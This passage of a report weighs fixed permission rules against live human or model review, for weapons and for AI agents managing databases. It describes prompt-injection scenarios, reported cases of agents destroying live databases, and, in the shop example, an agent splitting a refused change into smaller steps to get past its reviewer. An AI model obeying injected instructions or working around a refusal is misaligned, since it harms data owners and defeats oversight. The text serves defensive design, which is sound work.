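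### Montgomery's case for trusting the machine

Montgomery argues that US policy-makers insist on human judgment because they wrongly assume there will be time for it. China has put supersonic anti-ship missiles on Fiery Cross Reef in the South China Sea, and US destroyers regularly sail nearby to contest China's claims there. In Montgomery's view, requiring the crew to approve every shot endangers the ship, which may be lost before anyone responds.

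However, a misfire in peacetime could start a war, a risk Montgomery also takes seriously. When the destroyer USS William P. Lawrence passed the reef in 2016, China sent three warships and two fighter jets. A missile launched by mistake during such an encounter could look like an attack on China.

Whether automatic fire is worth this risk depends on how often the contacts that trigger it are real missiles. Suppose automatic fire saves the ship from half of the real missiles that would otherwise sink it, and that a person would have prevented every wrong shot. If a wrong shot is as bad as losing the ship, automatic fire is worthwhile only when more than two-thirds of these contacts are real missiles. If a wrong shot is ten times as bad, because it might start a war, the share must exceed 95%.

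As with Patriot, the share depends on the mix of traffic. It would be very low on an ordinary patrol, which favours keeping a person in the loop, but could be high enough in a missile war to favour automatic fire. The risk of war cited in the reply applies to both choices, since losing a destroyer and its crew could also start one.

A false alarm in September 1983 shows how a person can catch a machine's error when there are minutes to decide. A Soviet warning system reported that the US had launched five nuclear missiles. Soviet doctrine required the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, to report an attack. He thought a first strike with only five missiles made no sense, so he reported a malfunction instead. The satellites had mistaken sunlight reflecting off clouds for missile launches. Scharre notes that nobody knows what Petrov's superiors would have done with a report of an attack. The case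 is good evidence for having a person decide during operation when a wrong decision could start a nuclear war, but it doesn't help a crew that has only ten seconds to decide.

Montgomery doesn't fully resolve the conflict. She writes that in tense areas that are neither at peace nor at war, short reaction times favour trusting the machine, but the risk of escalation requires rules of engagement that favour the human. Her most useful advice is to work out and practise the conditions for automatic fire well before a commander has to choose. On an Aegis ship, that would mean agreeing which warnings justify activating a tested doctrine package. This works only if some warning comes before the missile crosses the horizon.

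### Comparing the cost per action

When there is time to ask, the choice depends on cost. Fixing permission in advance is cheaper per action when

F/n + q·u < e·c + d

where

- F is the cost of writing and testing the rule
- n is the number of times the system uses it before someone has to rewrite it
- q is the chance that a use is a case the rule's writers did not foresee, and u is what such a case costs
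- e is the chance of a wrong live decision, and c is what it costs
- d is the cost of the delay for each live decision, including the reviewer's time

Suppose a company has an agent that deletes old test databases. A rule could let it delete only databases on the test server that nobody has used for a week. Writing and testing the rule costs $2,000. In 0.1% of uses, someone still needed the database, and recreating it costs $500. Alternatively, a model could review each request for $0.05, including the cost of waiting. One request in 500 is dangerous, and the model misses 11% of those, as in Anthropic's experiment, so it wrongly approves 0.022% of all requests. Each mistake costs $5,000 because the model can approve a deletion on any server.

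The table also includes a person who misses 86.4% of dangerous requests, as the paid testers in the same experiment did, and whose time costs $2 per decision.

| Cost per use | Rule, 10,000 uses | Rule, 1,000 uses | Reviewing model | Person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the rule | $0.20 | $2.00 | – | – |
| Mistakes | $0.50 | $0.50 | $1.10 | $8.64 |
| Delay | – | – | $0.05 | $2.00 |
| Total | $0.70 | $2.50 | $1.15 | $10.64 |

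The rule costs less than the model at 10,000 uses but more at 1,000. They break even at $2,000 ÷ ($1.15 − $0.50), or about 3,100 uses. The rule becomes cheaper than the person after about 200 uses. These figures are invented, except for the two miss rates, and they leave out mistaken refusals and the cost of setting up the reviewer.

Paying a specialist to review each action can be cheaper than writing a rule when the same agent changes the live customer database. Suppose the agent makes 20 such changes before the rule needs rewriting, 5% of them lead to a mistake because they raise something the rule's writers did not foresee, and each mistake costs $20,000. A $2,000 rule then costs an average of $1,100 per change, including mistakes. A specialist who spends $100 of working time on each change and makes a mistake in 1% of them costs an average of $300. The company should pay for the specialist,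 provided that the specialist's error rate is that low.

The least certain number is usually q. In the test-database example, if q is above 0.23%, the rule can't beat the model no matter how many times it is used. To be 95% confident that q is below that, the company would need about 1,300 uses in a row without an unforeseen case. It can get some of this evidence with little effort by replaying past deletions against a draft of the rule, though old records won't contain new kinds of situations.

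People's estimates of rare failures are a poor substitute for such tests. Scharre cites the physicist Richard Feynman, who found that estimates at NASA of the chance of losing a space shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100 among working engineers to 1 in 100,000 among managers. If q were 1 in 100 in the test-database example, the rule would never be a better choice than the model. If q were 1 in 100,000, the rule would become the better choice after about 1,750 uses. A manager who wants the rule could therefore justify it just by choosing an optimistic estimate.

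The formula also doesn't account for mistakes that happen close together. If each of 10,000 uses has a 0.1% chance of being an unforeseen case, the company should expect about ten such cases. If they are spread over a year, someone can correct the rule after the first, but if they all come in one night, the agent may delete ten databases before anyone looks. Scharre makes this argument about weapons, where the damage depends on how long a failure continues before a person can correct it. A person who approves each shot can stop after one mistake, while a fully autonomous weapon could repeat it until it runs out of ammunition. Using a model to review agents' actions carries some of the same risk, because many agents may rely on the same model and be affected by the same errors.

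An average is also a poor guide when a single mistake could be ruinous. Knight lost so much in 45 minutes that small savings on ordinary trades could hardly have made up for it. If one wrong action could destroy a company or kill people, the system needs a limit on the damage it can do, whichever procedure looks better on average.

### Rules and standards in law

Legislators face a similar choice. They can set a speed limit of 55 miles per hour, or forbid driving at an unreasonable speed and let courts decide later what counts as unreasonable. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) calls the first kind of law a rule, because its content is decided before people act, and the second a standard, because its content is decided afterwards.

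In Kaplow's analysis, rules usually take more work to create than standards but less work to interpret and apply each time. A rule is therefore more likely to be worthwhile for something that happens often, because lawmakers do the work once and everyone uses the result. F/n expresses the same idea for an agent's permissions.

Kaplow also separates this choice from how detailed the law should be. A rule can contain many exceptions, and a judge can apply a standard crudely, though people often complain that rules are crude. So an organisation whose rule blocks too much legitimate work should try a more precise rule before it turns to live decisions. More precise rules can cause problems too, as Aegis crews discovered when their doctrine statements began to interact.

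The comparison with law is imperfect because a driver learns what a court considers reasonable only after the journey, while an agent can ask its reviewer before it acts. Uncertainty about a standard is therefore less of a problem for the agent, but other people still can't know in advance what the reviewer will allow.

### What others can do with a known rule

The formula leaves out the value of a rule to people who neither wrote it nor operate the system. Kaplow argues that people are more likely to follow a law when they can easily find out how it applies to their plans. A known permission can also help people around a machine. Submarine crews who knew about a CAPTOR minefield could avoid it, and engineers who know that an agent deletes only unused test databases can keep important work elsewhere. This benefit can justify a rule that otherwise seems not quite worth making, especially if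 many people share a system with the agent.

People get this benefit only if they can learn the rule and it describes what the machine will do. Following the published procedure did not protect the Tornado's crew from the Patriot computer's criteria. A company that wants others to plan around a rule should publish it in plain words and test whether the agent follows it.

Enemies can also plan around a rule. Scharre uses the term "behavioural hacking" for exploiting a system's predictable behaviour without breaking into it. In 2015 US prosecutors charged a London trader with using automated trading to manipulate the market around the 2010 flash crash. A senior regulator said that the trader's conduct was "at least significantly responsible" for an imbalance in orders that contributed to the crash. Other research points to several causes, but the crash still shows how trading programs that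 follow fixed rules can give an opportunity to anyone who learns those rules.

An attacker also changes the meaning of q. In ordinary use, unforeseen cases turn up by chance, but an attacker looks for them and can use the same one repeatedly. A rule that fails in 0.1% of normal uses might fail in nearly all of an attacker's attempts. Companies should therefore estimate q separately for actions that an outsider can influence, such as anything an agent does after reading a stranger's email.

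Secrecy helps in some cases, as when a navy tells its own commanders how a ship will respond without telling the enemy. Secrecy is less useful for a coding agent whose default rules anyone can read and whose software an attacker can install and test for weeks. Rules that restrict what an agent can reach remain more effective when attackers study them this way. If an agent has no password for the live database, an attacker who knows this gains very little. A deny rule that matches only the text of a command is much easier to get around.

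### Pressure and deception

People who decide during operation are less predictable, but others can wear them down, rush them or lie to them. Deptula, who commanded the force policing the no-fly zone over northern Iraq in 1998 and 1999, argues that well-designed AI would choose targets without the effects of stress, hunger or lack of sleep. This is a fair point in favor of a machine that applies settled criteria. But its designers may have been under pressure themselves, and if the criteria are wrong, the machine can be wrong every time.

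Pressure can also build up long before the decision. Montgomery quotes the captain of USS Sides, the frigate near the Vincennes whose crew correctly judged the airliner harmless. The captain recalled that intelligence messages predicted the worst case every day, partly so that their writers could later say they had given a warning. An officer who read only those messages, and never went on deck to see ordinary traffic in the Gulf, could become "quite paranoid about threats that didn't exist". A developer who receives many false security alerts could make the opposite error, missing a real one and approving too much.

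A fixed limit protects people from some of this pressure because the decision is no longer theirs. A developer who cannot give an agent access to the customer database cannot be persuaded to do so, whether by an impatient manager or through a convincing email. The pressure may shift to whoever can change the limit, but that person is usually less affected by the deadline and has more time to check the reasons given for the request.

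People resist some deceptions that would fool a simple machine. Scharre observes that a soldier who hears a radio order to attack friendly forces would probably recognise a trick, and that a crew would question target coordinates that matched its own base. A language model has more of this common sense than an if-then rule, which has none, but it can also be persuaded to do the wrong thing. A company therefore can't assume that the model combines a person's common sense with a rule's immunity to persuasion.

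Organisations may not notice bad live decisions, because a bad decision can turn out well. Montgomery retells the story of H. M. Denny, a lieutenant in Afghanistan in 2008. After a bomb hit his platoon's patrol, a helicopter crew asked to fire on four unidentified men nearby. Denny had twelve questions he couldn't answer in time and no authority to approve the attack, but he approved it. The men turned out to be insurgents. Denny saw the episode as a lesson in professional judgment, while Montgomery thinks he was lucky and warns against treating the decision as right because of its result. A company that estimates e only from accidents will also be judging decisions by their results. It should also review a sample of approvals that caused no harm and ask whether what the reviewer knew at the time justified them.

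### Who answers for the decision

A written order is easier to trace than a decision made in a few seconds. It can record who wrote the permission, who approved it and what they had tested. After a live decision, investigators may have to reconstruct what someone saw and believed under stress. Directive 3000.09, which Deptula quotes, requires appropriate care from people who authorise or direct the use of an autonomous weapon, or who operate it. Good records make it possible to hold the people who authorise its use to that duty.

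Often nobody has been held to account for live decisions that went wrong. Montgomery notes that the captain of the Vincennes finished the ship's deployment and received a medal for his service. The Army cleared the lieutenant in charge of the Patriot battery that shot down the Tornado, on the grounds that "she made the best call with the information she had". An Army board did recommend a reprimand after the later F/A-18 shootdown. Montgomery worries that people who expect to escape the consequences will take less care to prevent mistakes.

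Clearing the lieutenant may well have been fair. Under the Rendulic rule, a principle of the law of war, commanders must take all feasible steps to understand the situation but should be judged by the information reasonably available when they decided. An officer with a minute to decide can find out very little. The people who wrote the computer's criteria had years, so it is reasonable to expect them to have known which missiles Iraq owned. Fixing permission in advance therefore makes it fair to demand more of the people responsible, as well as making them easier to identify.

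This advantage disappears if nobody takes responsibility for the rule. A captain may activate doctrine that a committee drafted, on software that a contractor wrote. A company may accept an agent's default permissions without reading them, then blame the supplier for an accident. To prevent this, each rule should have one named person who can withdraw it and is accountable for it while it is in force. The record should also include the situations that person considered, so that investigators can later tell whether a case was unforeseeable or nobody had looked for it.

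## Combining fixed limits with escalation inside them

Few organisations need one procedure for everything a system does. They can fix in advance the most autonomy anyone may grant, and let a person or a reviewing model grant permissions within that limit as the work requires. Armed forces do this when a captain activates doctrine the crew has already tested, or when a commander asks for wider rules of engagement through a set procedure.

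### The procedure

1. Fix the outer limit, meaning the most that anyone may grant during operation. People who won't be working to the deadline should set it, and software outside the agent should enforce it.
2. Set a small starting permission that covers what nearly every task needs.
3. Name what triggers a request for more, such as a change to a live system.
4. Name who may grant each kind of request, whether that is a reviewing model or a particular person with a deputy.
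5. Make every grant expire, after a set time or when the task ends.
6. Decide what happens when nobody answers.

The outer limit has to hold even if every later decision goes wrong, so it should exclude actions whose misuse nobody could undo. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* gives similar advice but also allows these actions if a human approves each one separately.

An agent's total activity needs limits too, because an agent that may read one customer record at a time can eventually read them all. Wei and Xiong (2026), in *Access Control for Agentic AI*, point out that two agents that may each make one purchase will buy two items, even if the task needed only one. Surapani and colleagues, in their review of 89 sources, name limits on such totals as one of the main unsolved problems.

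Tomašev and colleagues propose that agents start with standing permissions for routine work that is low-stakes and easy to reverse. An agent would qualify through, for example, membership of an organisation, a safety certificate or a high enough reputation score. For high-stakes work, it would get access only when needed and for the length of the task, with human approval where appropriate. They did not test the proposal in an experiment. The reputation score is its weakest part because, as they acknowledge, an agent can raise its score by accepting easy tasks. An organisation can avoid this problem by basing standing permissions on the action's risk alone.

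### Making permission expire

Operating systems have long granted permissions temporarily. Pirch and colleagues give the example of `sudo`, a Unix command that lets an ordinary user act with higher privileges for a single task. They write that current agents have only limited controls of this kind.

Permissions expire most reliably when they expire automatically. A credential with a built-in end time stops working without anyone having to revoke it, while a saved "don't ask again" rule lasts until someone deletes it.

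Suppose an agent needs to change a live system three times a month, for 30 minutes each time. A standing permission gives it access for all 720 hours of a 30-day month, while grants that expire after 30 minutes give it access for only 1.5 hours, or about 0.2% of that time. An attacker who hijacks the agent at a random moment will almost always find it without access, but could wait for the next grant.

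Keeping a grant of autonomy short doesn't make the agent safer while the grant lasts. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized* (Mallett, 2026) reports that an agent in the code editor Cursor wiped a company's database in nine seconds.

Sometimes a grant has to end early. Tomašev and colleagues propose automatically cancelling an agent's credentials if its reputation score drops suddenly or monitoring software flags suspicious behaviour. The cancellation would also apply to any agents to which it had delegated work. Those agents should receive only the permissions their part of the task requires, so that a compromised one can't use all of the first agent's permissions.

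Withdrawing an agent's access rarely takes effect instantly. A service may keep accepting a cancelled credential for a while, and an action already under way may finish. Many databases check a password only when a connection opens, so whoever withdraws access also has to close the agent's open connections.

### Showing an agent the cost of its permissions

Agents usually learn about a limit only when they hit it. In October 2026, *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* proposed elastic least privilege, which lets an agent compare the permissions that different plans would need before it chooses one.

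The agent starts with a small baseline of permissions and can request more within an "envelope" set by its owner. The organisation's security staff also set a "ceiling" that forbids certain actions and combinations of actions. Together, they form the outer limit. Each extra permission is a lease that expires, and it draws on a slowly refilling budget for as long as the agent holds it. The agent can see how much more of the budget each tool would use and how much its unused permissions are using. It can release a permission early to save budget.

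The cost per minute is

s × (h₁w₁ + h₂w₂ + …)

where

- w is the power of each extra permission, for example 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for changing settings or other people's access
- h starts at 1 and rises when the agent makes many requests in a short time
- s rises as the session gets closer to a forbidden combination

In the proposal's example, no session may combine text from strangers, sensitive data and a way to send data out or change something outside. A session with one of these has an s of 1.5, and one with two has an s of 3. The system always refuses to add the third. It also tracks what the session has already read, so an agent can't read private code, give up access to it and then publish it.

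One simulated agent has to repair a public software project with a budget of 600 units, which refills at 5 units a minute. It has already read messages from strangers, so read access to the project's code uses 1.5 units a minute. Read and write access together would use (1 + 3) × 3 = 12 units a minute. The agent holds read access alone for six minutes, then holds both permissions for another six. Together they use 14 units a minute because the agent has made a second request. It releases both after using 93 units. Requesting both at the start and holding them for 20 minutes would have used 240.

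In another simulated task, a stranger sends the agent a message telling it to collect its user's private code and publish it. The agent gets read access to eight private projects, one a minute, and the rate at which it uses up its budget rises from 3.5 to 49.3 units a minute. The budget can't cover a ninth project, so the system sends the owner a single request that grows to cover 22 projects. When the budget runs out, the agent loses access to all eight. The ceiling blocks both of its attempts to publish.

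These numbers come from a short simulation with settings chosen to show the idea clearly, and the proposal reports no test with a real agent. The designers programmed the simulated agent to economise, but a real one might ignore the costs or save budget by leaving the job unfinished. The proposal suggests comparing four kinds of agent: those that see no costs, those with only an instruction to use few permissions, those that see costs, and those that see costs and have an enforced budget.

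According to the proposal, showing the agent costs adds no guarantee. The ceiling, the expiring leases and the budget provide the protection, and they work even if the agent ignores the costs. An attacker can still stop legitimate work by using up the budget.

The guarantees hold only if every route to a resource goes through the service that issues the credentials. Wei and Xiong cite a 2026 survey which found that about 41% of 7,973 online servers offering tools to agents required no login. An agent that can reach such a server can use its tools without a lease.

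### Vetoing a permitted action

A grant of autonomy can still be valid after the reasons for it have gone out of date. *Trust Is Not a Score* (Zabolotnii, 2026) proposes a "runtime assurance contract", a set of checks that the system runs just before an action. These include whether the information behind the action is current and, if the action needs review, whether a qualified person can answer in time. Every check must pass, and an unknown result counts as a failure.

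Suppose an agent is preparing a medication order from an old list of the patient's medicines. The contract requires it to refresh the list, then send the order to a clinician who has time to review it. If nobody reviews it, the agent waits or stops. An approval covers only the version the reviewer saw, so if the order or the patient's data changes afterwards, the agent has to ask again.

Zabolotnii warns against adding the results of separate checks into one score, because good results can then hide a serious failure. In a configuration taken from a software vendor's published example, three risks had weights of 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25, and the system refused an action at a total of 0.6, so no single risk could cause a refusal. On 87 invented cases in which a coding agent tried to make a change that was forbidden or required review, this score let through 80. Separate checks let through seven,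 and none after Zabolotnii fixed the gaps that the test had exposed. They also refused three of 87 harmless changes before the fixes and two after them.

A score with a much lower threshold did exactly as well as the separate checks. Designers can therefore use either method, as long as any single failure blocks the action.

The results were much worse on 124 new cases written by another company's model, which had read the policy but not the code for the checks. The checks let through 35 of the 79 bad changes and refused one of the 45 harmless ones. A veto helps only with problems that somebody has written a check for, but even without the cases that the checks were never meant to catch, they missed 16 of 62, or 26%.

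There is less evidence on overloaded reviewers. Zabolotnii wrote 18 test sequences, and the full contract gave the intended result in all of them. A version that accepted outdated approvals got 13 right, and one that assumed a reviewer was always available got 16. A later test with 72 attempted actions did not exercise this part of the design, because no action had to wait for an unavailable reviewer. A separately written system with the same features did equally well on that later test. Nobody has yet shown that the contract improves decisions in real use.

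### What developers, deployers and cloud platforms should provide

No single company controls every part of this design. The 2026 Singapore Consensus, which had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, divides the work of applying least privilege among the companies involved.

Agent developers should tie permissions to the current task instead of to the agent's lasting identity, and rule out some actions entirely. They should also build in a check before each tool call and limit how often an agent can call tools, so that attempts to gain more access stand out. Deployers, the organisations that put the agent to work, should fit its permissions to their own setting, decide which actions outside those permissions need fresh authorisation, and make sure the agent doesn't run with excessive access to the host computer. Cloud platforms should provide isolated environments with restricted access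 to files and networks. Whoever controls the product that people use is responsible for enforcing the isolation.

This guidance has no legal force. It also asks organisations to decide what happens to an agent's credentials when the agent keeps running after the user who authorised it has logged off. They could let the credentials expire, transfer them or require new authorisation. Expiry is the safer default because the agent might otherwise use them with nobody watching.

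The Consensus also favours relaxing approval requirements as an agent proves reliable. That is reasonable for the starting permission. But a good record on ordinary work is weak evidence of how the agent will handle a deceptive request, so it shouldn't be a reason to widen the outer limit.

### An agent that maintains a shop's database

An online shop has an agent that keeps its database fast and repairs faults. The shop keeps a live copy that customers use, a test copy and hourly backups. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, describes a case in which Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for the test one and destroyed it, and the backups restored only part of the data.

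The shop, its rules and its numbers are invented.

| Action | Who allows it | How long | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read both copies and the backups, except passwords and card details | Nobody needs to | Always | – |
| Pause the shop's checkout | Nobody needs to, but staff get an alert | Until staff or the agent reopen it | – |
| Change the test copy | A reviewing model | That change only | The change waits |
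| Change the live copy | The database manager on duty, or a deputy | 30 minutes | The live copy stays as it is |
| Change or delete backups | Nobody can | – | – |

The agent has a separate credential for each copy. If it confuses the two, as in Antipov's case, it gets a login error when it tries its test credential on the live copy. When the manager approves a change to the live copy, a credential service gives the agent write access to the tables in the request. After 30 minutes the service cancels the credential and closes any open connection. The backups are in an account that this service can't reach.

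The shop also borrows a check from runtime assurance contracts. The service issues a write credential only if a backup has succeeded within the last hour.

#### A routine day

In the morning, the agent notices that searching orders by postcode takes four seconds. The reviewing model approves adding an index, and the agent adds it to the test copy. The search now takes a tenth of a second.

At 14:00 the agent asks to do the same on the live copy. The request shows the exact command and two facts that the credential service itself looked up: the table has two million rows, and the last backup ran at 13:30. The manager approves at 14:05. The agent finishes and gives up its access at 14:12, 23 minutes early.

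The agent makes 40 other changes to the test copy that day. The reviewing model wrongly refuses one of them, and the agent gets it through by splitting it into smaller steps. The manager has had to make only one decision, so it is realistic to expect her to read the request properly.

#### An urgent fault at night

At 02:10 a faulty file from a supplier sets the prices of 212 products to zero. The agent detects the error, pauses the checkout at 02:12 and calls the manager on duty. She doesn't answer within ten minutes, so the system calls her deputy. Meanwhile, the agent copies the correct prices from the 02:00 backup into the test copy and checks the result.

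The deputy approves the repair at 02:31. Before the agent can run it, a second file sets another 40 prices to zero. The approval covered 212 products, so the agent has to ask again, and the deputy approves the new list at 02:35. The agent reopens the checkout at 02:46.

The checkout was closed for 34 minutes. If the shop normally sells $10 of goods a minute at that hour, it lost up to $340 in sales. If nobody had answered until 08:00, it would have lost up to $3,480. The shop can compare that amount with the cost of having staff on call. If this fault happened often, a rule that lets the agent restore zero prices without asking might be better under the earlier cost formula.

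The agent could limit the damage without waiting because the shop had already given it a safe way to stop sales. Without that option, an agent that treated silence as refusal would have let the shop give goods away all night. An attacker could trick the agent into closing the checkout, so staff get an alert each time it does this.

#### A deceptive request

Suppose the agent believes a stranger who poses as the database manager in an order's delivery notes. The stranger writes that the old backups break privacy law and tells the agent to delete them and then remove "duplicate" customers.

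The agent tries to delete the backups but can't, because no credential for that exists, and the failed attempt alerts the staff. It then asks for write access to the live customer table "to remove duplicate records". The manager sees in the request that the command would delete 48,000 of the 50,000 customers, and refuses.

If she approved it without reading, the agent could delete those customers within seconds, and the 30-minute limit wouldn't help. The shop could still restore the table from the last backup, losing at most about an hour of changes plus the time the restore takes. The rule that nobody can delete backups therefore matters more here than the approval does.

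The example also shows a weakness in the first row of the table. The agent can read every customer's name and address without asking, so a cleverer message could lead it to copy them into a part of the test database that outside contractors can see. Other companies are likely to have this problem too. In Noyan's permission tests, unneeded permission to read a database made up a quarter of the small model's excess grants and about a third of the risk from them. Noyan suggests splitting that permission by how sensitive the data is. The shop could let the agent read stock and orders freely and require approval for personal details.

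### Limits, renewals and complexity

People may set the outer limit too wide because nobody wants to be blamed for blocking an urgent repair. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* cites one security company's analysis in which accounts on cloud services used only 1% of their permissions. The owner of the limit can review which permissions the agent has used and remove the rest, but some unused permissions may be there for rare emergencies. Staff should rehearse those emergencies to check that the permissions are needed. A limit that is too wide does less harm when grants expire, because the agent doesn't hold every permission within the limit all the time.

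Temporary grants can also become permanent in practice, for example if the manager renews the agent's access every 30 minutes. The agent shouldn't be able to renew a grant itself, and each renewal should need a new reason. Under elastic least privilege, the system would count repeated grants and, if they became common, prompt the owner to consider adding that permission to the baseline. It would also flag baseline permissions that the agent no longer uses for removal. Frequent use shows that an agent needs a permission but doesn't make it safe to hold all the time, so the owner should be free to refuse. Someone should also review the whole baseline occasionally, because a series of small, reasonable additions can make it too broad.

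The objection that combining the two approaches adds complexity is harder to answer. Each new check can fail, block legitimate work or interact with another check, as Aegis crews found with their doctrine statements. Staff time is a bigger concern than computing time, because someone has to write the rules, keep them current and answer requests at night, while the policy software that Tallam tested makes a decision in a few millionths of a second.

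The best reply is to leave out parts that haven't been shown to help. The shop needs only five rules, separate credentials and one extra check. It leaves out budgets and visible costs, which would be hard to justify until someone shows that agents respond to them. The credential service is also a new point of failure. If it breaks during an emergency, nobody can give the agent access, so a senior employee should keep a separate administrator login that the agent can't use.

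### What an assessor should measure

An assessor can calculate most of these measures from the logs of requests, grants and actions.

| Measure | How to calculate it | What a poor result suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions used | Share of granted permissions that the agent used | The grants are too wide |
| Breaches | Actions outside the permissions in force, per task | The agent has a way around the controls |
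| Dangerous requests approved | Share of planted dangerous requests that reviewers approved | Reviewers lack time or information |
| False refusals | Share of harmless requests that reviewers or rules refused | The rules or the reviewer are too strict |
| Delay | Time from request to answer, with nights counted separately | Too few people can grant requests |
| Withdrawal time | Time from cancelling a grant to the last action under it | Services keep accepting old credentials |
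| Grants never withdrawn | Grants that still work after their end date, and grants renewed repeatedly | Temporary access has become permanent |
| Duplicate actions | Extra copies of an action after the agent retries it | The agent can't tell whether an action succeeded |
| Approvals per task | Human approvals for each finished task | Reviewers may stop reading |

Wei and Xiong propose five of these measures: permissions used, breaches, withdrawal time, duplicate actions and approvals per task. They add a sixth, which compares the permissions granted with the smallest set the task needed. It is harder to calculate because the assessor has to consider other ways of doing the task. They haven't yet applied the measures to a working system. They also note that existing benchmarks mostly leave out excess permissions, withdrawal time and duplicate actions, so an assessor has few outside figures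 to compare against and may have to track one organisation's results over time.

The assessor should report the measures alongside how much work the agent completes, since an agent that can do nothing will never breach a limit. The assessor should also be cautious about small tests, because reviewers who refuse all 30 planted requests could still be missing almost 10% of dangerous requests in general.

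The average delay should include requests that nobody answered, for example by counting the time until the agent gave up. Otherwise the figure improves when staff ignore difficult requests. To estimate false refusals, someone who knows the work has to read a sample of refused requests, because the log doesn't show which ones were harmless.

The assessor needs to test withdrawal on a running agent, because the log of grants shows only when access should have ended. The assessor can cancel a grant while the agent is changing the test copy and record when the changes stop.
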